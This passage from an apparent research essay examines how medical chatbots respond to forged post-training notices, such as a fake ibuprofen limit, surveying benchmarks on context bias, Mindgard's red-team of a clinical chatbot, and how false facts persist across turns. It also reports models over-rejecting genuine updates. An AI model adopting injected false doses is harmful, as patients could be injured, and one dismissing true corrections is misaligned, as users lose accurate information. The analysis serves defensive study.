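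A developer could try to bring claims under the hierarchy by adding a rule to the system prompt that users can't announce changes to doses. A user's notice would then conflict with an instruction, and the reliability figures above would become relevant. But the rule can't be to distrust everything a user writes. Although the patient with the headache isn't a source on what the ibuprofen label allows, she is the best available source on whether she has a headache, and perhaps on whether she still takes warfarin. The chatbot's advice is dangerous if it ignores her on those points.

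Ranking documents above users wouldn't solve the problem, because a forged document can enter the document store too. McCauley and colleagues distinguish content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it, and they point out that a document doesn't gain authority by claiming it. Software can apply that test by checking where a document came from. A model that has only the text in its context has to judge the claim largely by how plausible it looks, and it can't check a regulatory change made after its training against what it learned.

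## Why a notice dated after training can displace what the model learned

When someone pastes in a forged notice that the labelled limit for ibuprofen has risen to 2,400 milligrams a day, the model's context contradicts its weights, which support a limit of 1,200. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The old figure remains in the weights, but the notice makes the model likely to write the new one.

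A model can settle such a conflict wrongly in either direction, and Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, gave a formula for each error. Let $q$ be a question and $c$ a document supplied with it. Let $r(q)$ be the model's answer without the document, which they call its prior, and $r(q \mid c)$ its answer with the document. Then

$$\text{prior bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c)\text{ is wrong} \mid c\text{ is right and } r(q)\text{ is wrong}\,]$$

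$$\text{context bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c)\text{ is wrong} \mid c\text{ is wrong and } r(q)\text{ is right}\,]$$

A model that ignored every document would have no context bias but a prior bias of 100%, and these figures would be reversed for a model that copied every document. A forged notice exploits context bias, but a model with a high prior bias would miss genuine changes to a drug's label.

### What ClashEval found in 2024

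Wu and colleagues wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects. For 249 of them, the answer was a drug dose from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. In the documents for the dose questions, they multiplied the correct dose by each of ten factors, from 0.1 to 10, and checked which answer each model gave.

When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both models followed the document in about 90% of cases. Claude Opus was therefore misled about half as often but accepted true corrections at about the same rate, which suggests that developers can make a model harder to mislead without making it reject more true corrections.

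One dose question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 milligrams.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 20 mg |
| 3 mg (0.1 times the reference) | 20 mg |
| 12 mg (0.4 times) | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg (1.5 times) | 45 mg |
| 300 mg (10 times) | 20 mg |

GPT-4o adopted a dose that was 1.5 times the correct one and ignored a dose that was 10 times the correct one. Mindgard's tripled OxyContin dose lies between those two errors. The GPT-4o example is only one question, and it doesn't count towards context bias because the model's own answer was also wrong. Distance from that answer doesn't fully explain the result, since the model answered 20, which is closer to 12 than to 45.

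Across the whole dataset, models were less likely to adopt a document's answer when it was further from the truth or when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model had given to the tokens of its own answer. In the steepest case, when that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of following the document was 4.5 points lower. Confidence therefore gives some protection, but not much, and it can be misplaced. GPT-4o gave its own answers on drug doses an average probability of 82%, but only 58% were right.

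In a separate comparison, adding four more related documents to the context reduced GPT-4o's rate of adopting the wrong answer from 58.2% to 38.3%. Its rate of following a correct document fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%.

### Newer models

The models in ClashEval are more than two years old. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave newer models a simpler test of 450 trivia questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Each question came right after a sentence containing a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4%.

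Lack of knowledge only partly explains why GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence, since it had answered 62% of the questions correctly without it. In a variant that reminded the model of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence as often on questions it had got right as on those it had got wrong.

A better explanation is that models treat a statement followed by a question as a reading exercise and take the answer from the text. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer from their own knowledge but left the false sentence in the context, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, while DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. At least in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the learned answer was still available, and the instruction largely determined whether they used it.

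These results also qualify ClashEval's finding about confidence. When given only the false sentence and the question, four of the five models followed the sentence almost as often on well-known facts as on obscure ones. Most of them showed a clear difference once they had given their own answer in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence on 94.6% of obscure facts and 71.0% of well-known ones. The standard dose of a common drug is presumably a well-known fact, but even a 71.0% rate would be alarming in a medical service.

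### What the later date changes

Most of these experiments set up a plain contradiction. A film has one director, so the model's answer and the sentence can't both be right. A drug label is different because it can change. Let $d(t)$ be the labelled limit for ibuprofen at time $t$. Suppose a model whose training ended in 2024 learned that

$$d(2024) = 1{,}200 \text{ mg}$$

A notice claiming that the 2024 limit was 2,400 milligrams would contradict what the model learned, but a notice giving that figure for 2026 would not, because the limit could have changed. Rejecting the second notice also requires assuming that the limit has not changed since 2024. Training data can support an estimate of how rarely such limits change, but it cannot show whether this one did. Even high confidence in the 2024 limit is therefore weaker evidence about the 2026 limit.

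Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured how models behave when they have no knowledge to check a passage against. They wrote false news-style passages about 3,629 real events, some before the models' training cutoffs and some after. Their standard prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed if the passage contradicted it. The table shows how often five models adopted the false answer anyway.

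| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted most of the false passages about older events but hardly any about newer ones. A stronger warning, which told the model to put its own knowledge first, restored most of the correct answers about older events that another prompt had caused o4-mini to abandon. But on a set of newer events, the warning only reduced o4-mini's rate of adopting the false answer from 82.3% to 75.2%.

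The two sets of events also differ in topic and difficulty, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about newer events, so the passage was usually their only source. Relying on it is more reasonable than giving up a dose learned in training. A forged notice changing the ibuprofen limit falls somewhere between these cases, because the model learned the old limit but its training can't show whether that limit still applies.

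The problem persists in more recent models. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to forecast share prices and other outcomes from recent news. When the context included an invented article, most forecasts that had contradicted the article changed to agree with it. A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect.

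Studies disagree on whether context overrides a model's knowledge more easily for facts that change over time than for facts that don't. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) reported that changing facts were harder to override, while a benchmark called MuLan found them easier. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, by Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), reproduced both results. It then applied each study's method to the other's questions and tried models of other sizes, and neither conclusion held up in general. The disagreement comes partly from how the studies defined a changing fact. DYNAMICQA counted Wikipedia edits, and more than half of its "temporal" facts had only two edits, one more than its static facts. MuLan's selection seems closer to real change, but its pattern appeared in only one of the three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 that Dey and colleagues tested. All of these models were small, with at most 12 billion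 parameters.

Models don't seem to apply a rule that newer information replaces older information. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes models that had learned up-to-date facts but often went back to outdated answers when the researchers attached an old passage. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) likewise found that models struggle when the context contains documents from several dates. A notice's later date removes one of the few good reasons to reject it, but the date probably isn't what makes a model follow the notice, since models follow old text too.

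A later date may make a false claim look more suspicious to a model that is asked to judge it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, gave some of their false claims dates in the future. When asked whether a passage was misinformation, all 12 models they tested caught these claims more often than undated ones. On facts the model already knew, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 91.4% to 99.3%. But the test scored only false passages, so a model that labelled every passage misinformation would have scored 100%. When the researchers instead asked an ordinary question and supplied one false passage, every model kept its own correct answer less than 20% of the time. A clinical chatbot may therefore be able to recognise a fabricated update as suspicious and still rely on it when answering a patient.

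### Inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that settle these conflicts. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the answer in the context. This raised the hope that turning a few heads up or down could make a model more sceptical. But Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not work reliably.

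Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied conflicts between texts in a model's context. They found internal signs that seven models detect these conflicts, even though they often fail to resolve them. The models also tended to favour whichever evidence came first. If a medical service places the drug label before the conversation, this tendency might lead the model to favour the genuine label over a forged notice, but the researchers didn't test medical conversations.

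### How much a notice should count

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far anyone should believe a notice. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{change} \mid \text{notice})}{P(\text{no change} \mid \text{notice})} = \frac{P(\text{change})}{P(\text{no change})} \times \frac{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{no change})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds that the change is real before the notice appears. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the notice is to appear if the change is real than if it isn't.

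The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the prior odds that a particular drug's standard dose has tripled since the cutoff are 1 to 10,000. A user then types a notice announcing exactly that. If the dose really had tripled, some users would paste in the announcement, so the notice is some evidence for the change. But people can also type such a notice when nothing has changed, whether to deceive the chatbot, to test it or because someone fooled them. Say the notice is ten times likelier if the change is real. Then

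$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10 = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

which is a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose the same words arrive through a channel that the service has authenticated as the regulator's own. A false notice could still get through if the regulator made a mistake or someone broke into the channel, but that should be very rare. Say the notice is 100,000 times likelier if the change is real. Then

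$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 100{,}000 = \frac{10}{1}$$

and the probability is about 91%.

The two notices could have identical text. The difference between 0.1% and 91% comes entirely from their sources. Official wording should add very little to a typed notice's credibility because a forger can copy it, although it may still sway a model. Repetition should also add little, since the same person can type the notice twice.

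The size of the claimed change also matters. If the prior odds of a small revision to a guideline were 1 to 100, the same typed notice would raise its probability to about 9%. It is therefore sensible for a model to accept larger claimed changes less often, as the models in ClashEval did. But a 9% probability is too low to justify changing a dose, and a small false change can also harm a patient.

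Even a 91% probability may not be enough to act on, because it leaves roughly one chance in eleven that the dose is three times too high. For an opioid, that risk would justify a call to a pharmacist. If the probability is 0.1%, the chatbot can give the dose it learned, say how old its information is and explain that it can't confirm the notice, without accusing the user of lying.

A language model doesn't do this calculation when it writes a reply. It could learn to respond roughly as if it did, but only if the surrounding software marked which notices were authenticated.

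### The cost of rejecting genuine updates

A developer could stop forged notices by having the chatbot reject every claimed change after its training cutoff, but the chatbot would then also reject genuine changes, some of which are just as surprising.

On 10 November 2025, the US health department (HHS) announced that the medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was starting to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause. A boxed warning is the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label. The warnings had been in place since the early 2000s, and the FDA wanted to remove their references to cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. It has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, and 29 companies have submitted proposed changes.

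This would look a lot like a forgery to a model trained before November 2025. An agency was suddenly dropping warnings about three serious conditions after more than twenty years, and the press release described those two decades as a time of "fear and misinformation" about the treatment. Mindgard's false vaccine notice also announced a sudden reversal of established policy. A chatbot that judged the two by how surprising they were might reject both, and would then tell women that their medicine carried warnings the FDA had removed from its label.

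Applying the announcement too broadly would also be a mistake. In November 2025 the FDA had only begun the process of changing the labels, so the old ones were still in use. It also wasn't seeking to remove the boxed warning about endometrial cancer from systemic products that contain oestrogen alone. A good answer therefore depends on the product and the date as well as on whether the announcement is real.

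Rejecting updates also preserves the model's existing mistakes. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time on Guan and colleagues' questions about revised clinical guidelines. A doctor who pasted in the current guideline would be trying to correct that kind of error.

Chatbots have already denied real news. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a journalist at *Wired* asked several of them about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened, and Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right. Two days later, journalism researchers at Columbia University put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered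 correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed the software's inconsistent use of search. These single replies don't establish an error rate, but they show that a chatbot can dismiss a true report and leave the user thinking someone has deceived them.

Zhang and Stadie showed four models news passages one at a time, gave the date and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models flagged 97.9% of the invented passages, but also 45.7% of the genuine ones. The false alarm rate ranged from 19.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. If a medical service received 100 notices, one of them forged, and its model judged them equally well, the model would almost certainly flag the forgery, along with about 45 genuine notices.

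A milder approach is to tell the model to check a passage and decline to answer if it doesn't trust the passage. When Lai and Huang tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on events after its training cutoff, the model's rate of adopting false answers fell from 71.6% to 60.9%. Its accuracy on true passages fell further, from 71.6% to 56.0%, mostly because it declined to answer questions it had previously got right.

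The models in Zhang and Stadie's experiment did much better when they could compare passages. They picked out the fabricated passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated. So they can detect some difference between invented and genuine news, but a chatbot given a single pasted notice has nothing to compare it with and isn't told whether it is fabricated.

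## Which false medical claims change answers most often

A chatbot that can't check a pasted notice has to judge it by its content and the source it cites. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, measured how much each matters by adding false sentences to medical questions. Sentences that cited an authority changed far more answers than sentences that cited a patient, and false rules changed more answers than irrelevant details did.

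### One false sentence per question

The benchmark has 10,932 multiple-choice questions. Most come from medical exams, about a fifth follow patients through stages of care, and 93 come from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote 48,889 false sentences, one to support each wrong option. The researchers tested 11 model configurations: four commercial models at two levels of reasoning effort each, and three smaller open models, one of them trained for medicine.

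Each configuration answered the questions as written and again with a single false sentence attached. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\text{wrong with the false sentence} \mid \text{right without it}]$$

This is essentially the quantity that ClashEval calls context bias. It averaged 51.5%, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

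Out of 1,000 questions, an average model would get 711 right without the false sentence. With it, the model would lose 51.5% of those, about 366, and keep 345. But its accuracy with the false sentence is 38.0%, or 380 right answers, so about 35 must come from questions it originally got wrong. A false sentence can make a model switch from a wrong option to the right one by chance. These figures are approximate because multiplying two averages isn't the same as averaging the products. Calculating the loss separately for each configuration and then averaging gives about 361 lost answers instead of 366.

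After the false sentence was added, 45.4% of the originally correct answers switched to the wrong option it promoted. Another 6.1% switched to a different wrong option, and some of those switches may reflect ordinary instability in the answers. The benchmark has no condition with a harmless extra sentence, which would have shown how many.

Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort had the best accuracy on the plain questions, 83.5%, and one of the highest attack success rates, 65.0%. Another Gemini model wrote the false sentences, but this probably doesn't explain the high rate. On 600 of the questions, the rate was 63.8% with the original sentences and 63.0% after GPT-5.4 rewrote them.

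### Whom the claim cites

Zhou and colleagues presented each claim in one of three ways: as an unsourced statement, as something the patient believed or reported, or as the content of a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol. The table shows attack success rates for some configurations and the mean for all 11.

| Model and reasoning effort | No source | Patient | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
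| GPT-5.4, medium | 55.1% | 6.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 58.2% | 12.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 84.6% | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 41.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 67.7% | 14.0% | 78.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 75.4% | 38.0% | 80.9% |
| Mean of all 11 | 65.2% | 18.5% | 69.5% |

Claims attributed to the patient misled the models much less often than plain statements or claims citing an authority. Citing an authority added only about four points to a plain statement on average, and at medium effort the plain statement misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often. An official name therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, and it is mostly enough that the claim isn't attributed to the patient. The gap between patient claims and the other two remained when the researchers rotated the three sources among the same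 questions for three of the models, so it doesn't come from which questions got which source.

One reason may be that "the patient believes X" can be true even when X is false, so a model can accept the statement and still give the right answer. If the prompt simply states X, accepting the statement means accepting the false claim itself. "Patient" here describes how the claim is worded, not who types it. Someone who pastes a forged bulletin into a chatbot may well be a patient, but the model still receives an authority claim.

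In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) re-ran 8,627 of the questions on three models and again found that the models gave less weight to claims from patients. They also compared two kinds of false sentence, one giving fabricated evidence for a wrong option and one only asserting that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time with the evidence and 49% of the time with the bare assertion, and the other two models also chose it more often with the bare assertion. A false claim therefore doesn't need a supporting argument to change an answer. In a multiple-choice test, though, a sentence that names the answer may look like an answer key, so the 49% may not carry over to a conversation.

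### Invented exceptions and altered numbers

The false sentences also differed in what they claimed:

| Kind of false content | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|
| An invented exception, warning or contraindication | 64.1% |
| An altered threshold or reference value | 60.9% |
| A reversed relationship or sequence | 53.4% |
| A real feature of the case, reinterpreted to fit the wrong answer | 50.4% |
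| An irrelevant detail | 20.9% |

A false rule can determine a model's answer by itself. If the model accepts that the standard drug is forbidden for the type of patient in question, it has to choose another drug. An irrelevant detail can distract the model, but the usual reasoning still leads to the right answer.

This ranking is less certain than the one for sources because the five rates come from different sets of questions. An invented exception only suits a question about treatment, and an irrelevant detail only suits one with a long case description. Linzmayer and Elhadad found no comparable effect of content in their re-run, and noted that differences between kinds of content were mixed up with differences between sources. Irrelevant details changed answers least often in all 11 configurations, so that difference is probably real, but the three-point gap between exceptions and thresholds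 may not be.

A fabricated update tends to have the stronger features on both lists, because it states a rule and either cites an authority or at least presents the rule as fact. Of the false claims Mindgard got from Doctronic's chatbot, the tripled OxyContin dose resembles an altered threshold, and the suspension of COVID-19 vaccines resembles an invented reason to withhold standard care.

Zhou and colleagues report the effects of source and content separately, so they give no rate for an official-sounding change to a number. For the models they tested, that rate is probably higher than 60.9%, an average that includes the patient claims, which rarely worked. Their sentences also didn't claim that a rule had changed since training, as a fabricated update does, so the models could more easily rely on what they had learned.

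### When the context also contains the truth

In a second version of the test, the researchers added a sentence for every answer option, a true one for the right answer and false ones for the rest. The attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%. Accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences, because the average configuration lost more than 100 correct answers out of 1,000 questions and gained about as many.

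Adding a sentence in support of every option, rather than a single false sentence, has two effects. The context no longer favours one wrong answer, so the model can rely on what it learned in training. The context also includes a true sentence that directly supports the right answer. The experiment can't separate these effects, but the true sentence's effect is likely to be strong. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's re-run, a true sentence alone led all three models to choose the right option more than 88% of the time.

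A true statement helped some models more than others. With it, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each abandoned fewer than 10% of their correct answers, while MedGemma, which was trained for medicine, still abandoned 52.0%. Web search, which can supply such a statement, also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more than the smaller Flash-Lite.

This is a reason for a medical chatbot to retrieve the real drug label, if the label covers the disputed point and the model is good at choosing between conflicting statements. But in MedMisBench, neither the true nor the false sentence was presented as replacing the other. A forged update also says that the label is out of date, and a model that accepts this has a reason to discard the true statement.

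### Why longer reasoning helped some models and hurt others

Higher reasoning effort, which makes a model write out more working before it answers, slightly lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 (from 39.6% to 36.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 42.6% to 39.9%). But it raised the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 61.7% to 65.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (from 37.5% to 54.0%), even though both Gemini models got more of the plain questions right.

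A model can use extra reasoning to test the added sentence against the rest of the case, or it can accept the sentence and work out what follows. Flash-Lite's rates in the table of sources suggest the latter. With more reasoning, its rate stayed at 14% for patient claims but rose by 26 points for plain statements and almost 24 points for authority claims, the two kinds that read like established facts. Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that deliberation can weaken a model's ability to reject rule-like premises. The rates alone can't show how the model used the extra reasoning.

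### How dangerous the wrong answers were

To find out how many of the changed answers to exam questions were dangerous, a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty-four (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the false claim, and could have seriously harmed someone who acted on them. Another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. The models answered correctly and rejected the claim in only five cases.

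The sample suggests that somewhat under half of the wrong answers could have seriously hurt someone. It does not show that 38% of false claims lead to dangerous advice, because it contained more failures than usual. At least 75 of the 89 answers (84%) were wrong, compared with 47% to 70% for the same three configurations in the full benchmark with a false sentence attached.

Reviewers also differed in their judgements of harm. Where two people rated the same answer, the count of 34 uses the more cautious rating. Counting only answers that both reviewers independently judged harmful lowers the share to 20.2%.

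The panel also checked the questions. They thought the original answer was still the best one in 75 of the 89 cases, and that the added sentence was clearly false in only 65. Some answers that the benchmark counted as failures may therefore be defensible. That doesn't account for the harm, though, because the share of seriously harmful answers was higher among the clear falsehoods, at 29 of 65 (44.6%).

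### Invented terms, hospital notes and impossible requests

Other studies have tried different kinds of false content and counted different things as failures, so their rates aren't directly comparable with MedMisBench's.

In 2025, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether models would notice a medical term that doesn't exist. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), doctors wrote 300 short cases, each with one made-up detail such as a syndrome or a lab test. Six models endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or otherwise treated it as real in 50% to 82.7% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 53%. A response could count as a failure without containing a wrong diagnosis or treatment, so this is a looser definition of failure than a changed answer. The result is still relevant to forged notices, because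 the models mostly treated the made-up terms as genuine even though nothing in their training defined them.

Omar and colleagues' second study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, compared how often models accepted false claims in different kinds of text. HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that the study put more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. The prompts used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, 140 examples of health misinformation from social media, and simulated cases. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the social media posts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%.

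The posts contained popular rumours, which the models may well have seen debunked in training. The notes contained newly invented claims, including advice to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. Because the claims differed, comparing the notes and posts doesn't quite establish what Eyal Klang, a senior author, concluded in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, that how a claim is written affects these models' answers more than whether it is correct.

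A better test in the same study varied only how the prompt introduced the same claims. Attributing a claim to an experienced senior clinician made the models more likely to accept it overall, while saying that many people supported it made them almost 20 percentage points less likely to. The models seem to have learned to discount appeals to popularity in medicine, but not appeals to seniority.

Models can also write false medical text on request, even when they can identify the correct facts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models for text that treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. They did this for 50 drugs, and earlier work had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B complied 47 times. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests,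 but only 21 of the 50.

These are old models, and they failed mainly by doing what the user asked, without being shown any forged evidence. They knew the right fact, but the request didn't prompt them to check it. But a patient who doesn't know that two names refer to one drug could ask such a question honestly, and would get a confident explanation of a difference that doesn't exist.

### Is a model right to accept the premise?

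One reasonable objection to the multiple-choice results is that exam candidates are supposed to take the text of a question as given. If it says that the hospital's protocol requires one test before another, a good student answers within that protocol, even if other hospitals do things differently. On this view, a model that follows the added sentence is taking the exam as intended, and scoring its answer as a failure is a mistake.

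The panel's review suggests that this is true of some of the questions, but it can't be true of all of them. A question can specify facts about its patient, such as failing kidneys, but it can't make an unsafe dose safe. A candidate who knows the true limit has good reason to think the question contains an error.

Omar and colleagues' 2026 study is a more convincing reply, because its basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information, which nobody could read as an instruction to accept the text. HealthManagement reports that the models still accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases, so the problem isn't only a product of exam conventions. But GPT-4o's rate in that study was 10.6%, far below the much newer GPT-5.4's 36.1% in MedMisBench, which suggests that the exam format does inflate the rates.

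Free-text answers point the same way. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, gave five open models 500 health questions along with a false claim from the user, in 1.2 million trials. The models gave in 2.5% of the time when the claim came with the question, and 7.0% of the time when the user raised it after a correct answer. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, also took part in Linzmayer and Elhadad's multiple-choice test:

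| Test of GPT-OSS-120B | Sided with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, bare assertion | 62% |
| Multiple choice, fabricated evidence | 43% |
| Free text, claim in the question, no verified answer supplied | 1.6% |

The format may not account for the whole gap, because the questions and scoring also differed. GPT-OSS-120B also judged its own free-text answers, though its verdicts generally agreed with human ratings. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat a multiple-choice rate as the rate at which patients will get wrong answers.

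The pattern across claims partly held when the format changed. In the single-message trials, the models accepted an unsupported claim 2.0% of the time and accepted one citing fabricated guidelines from a fictitious organisation, a tactic close to Mindgard's, 3.1% of the time. They also accepted claims more often from users who said they were physicians.

Answering in free text doesn't by itself protect a chatbot. Lee and colleagues used fabricated evidence and other tailored injections in multi-turn dialogues and succeeded in 102 of 108. But a chatbot answering in free text can tell the user that it can't confirm a notice, which the exam format doesn't allow. For medical services, testing whether it does so is more useful than testing which letter it picks.

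### Models released since mid-2026

The commercial models in MedMisBench date from early 2026, and results for newer ones are mixed. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without offering any new symptoms. When the diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named an invented disease, the rates were 0% and 2.8%, compared with 50.0% for the older Gemma 3 27B.

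These low rates are encouraging, but they only cover patients' beliefs, the kind of source that misled models least in MedMisBench. They don't show how the same models would treat an official-looking notice. The diagnoses were also unstable. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, more often to one the patient hadn't suggested than to the one the patient had.

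Larger models did well under a different kind of pressure. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 mostly held to the facts in patient records as users pushed harder, up to claiming that a named doctor had verified something, though both models occasionally gave way. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse in *When Context Misleads* (2026), scoring 13.56% on a test of resistance to false rules. However, the misleading material in that test seems to work mainly through worked examples, which a forged notice wouldn't normally contain.

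A true notice can also mislead. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that false but relevant text led six models to the wrong answer on an average of 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. True text that didn't apply to the question did so on 29.3%. OLMo 2 13B raised the second average, but the other five models were still misled about a fifth of the time. A chatbot that applied the FDA's hormone therapy announcement too broadly would make the same mistake.

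## Why the false fact lasts through a session and how it can outlast it

MedMisBench scores a single answer, but a patient usually asks a chatbot several questions in a row. A forged notice she pastes in near the start can affect an answer she gets half an hour later, because the model rereads the notice before every reply.

### The whole transcript goes back in at every turn

Because the model itself keeps no record of the conversation, the software has to rebuild the context for every reply. Let $s$ be the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's message in turn $i$, and $r_i$ the chatbot's reply. Leaving out retrieved documents, the context for turn $t$ is

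$$C_t = (s,\ u_1,\ r_1,\ \dots,\ u_{t-1},\ r_{t-1},\ u_t)$$

If the forged notice is in $u_2$, it is also in $C_2$, $C_3$ and every later context. The weights stay the same throughout.

Services often store part of the calculation for text that hasn't changed, and some keep the transcript on a server so an app only has to send the newest message. Both practices save time and money, but each reply still depends on the whole transcript.

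Suppose the chat with the forged ibuprofen notice lasts ten turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply. In turn 1, the user asks about headaches, and the chatbot correctly gives the limit as 1,200 milligrams a day. In turn 2, she pastes in the notice, and the chatbot accepts it and now gives the limit as 2,400. In turn 3, she asks how to spread the tablets over the day, and it suggests 600 milligrams every six hours, a total of 2,400. Turn 4 is about taking tablets with food. In turn 5, she asks whether her sister can take the same amount, and the chatbot repeats the false limit.

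Turns 6, 7 and 8 are about sleep, coffee and screens, and the chatbot's answers look normal even though the notice is in the context for all of them. In turn 9 the user asks about taking ibuprofen for several days, and the chatbot tells her to stay under 2,400 mg a day. In turn 10 she asks for a few lines to show her pharmacist.

When the model writes those lines, it is reading the notice for the ninth time. Four of the chatbot's replies also state or assume the false limit, and only the turn 1 reply gives the true one. A real model might have rejected the notice in turn 2 or corrected itself later, but if it didn't, the transcript now favours the wrong figure much more heavily than it did at the start.

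### The chatbot's earlier answers as support

Those four replies add no evidence, because they all come from the notice. Someone who kept track of sources would count the five mentions as one. But a reply that gives 2,400 in confident medical prose looks just like a correct reply, and nothing in it shows that the figure came from the notice.

It is less clear how much a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. In Jeripity Venkata's trivia test, most models were harder to mislead about well-known facts once they had already answered, so a model that has given a false answer might also stick to it. But in Ping and colleagues' test, models gave in more often when they had already answered correctly. A direct test would delete the forged notice halfway through a conversation, keep the chatbot's replies to it, and check whether the chatbot still gave the false dose.

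This affects how to repair a poisoned conversation. Removing only the notice leaves the four replies in place. If the user writes that the notice was fake, the model has good reason to return to 1,200, but the notice and the replies remain, so it must resolve the conflict again in every later turn. Editing the message from turn 2 works better in services that then discard everything after it, but starting a new chat is the simplest fix.

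### How long false advice lasted in simulated consultations

The main medical evidence on persistence comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model. They wrote 12 scenarios, each with an unsuitable treatment for the model to recommend. Five promoted red ginseng, for instance to patients with cancer or bowel bleeding. Four promoted the opioid oxycodone for complaints such as cough or tension headache. The other three involved thalidomide in pregnancy, methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy, and a dangerous combination with an antidepressant. Thalidomide and methotrexate can cause severe birth defects.

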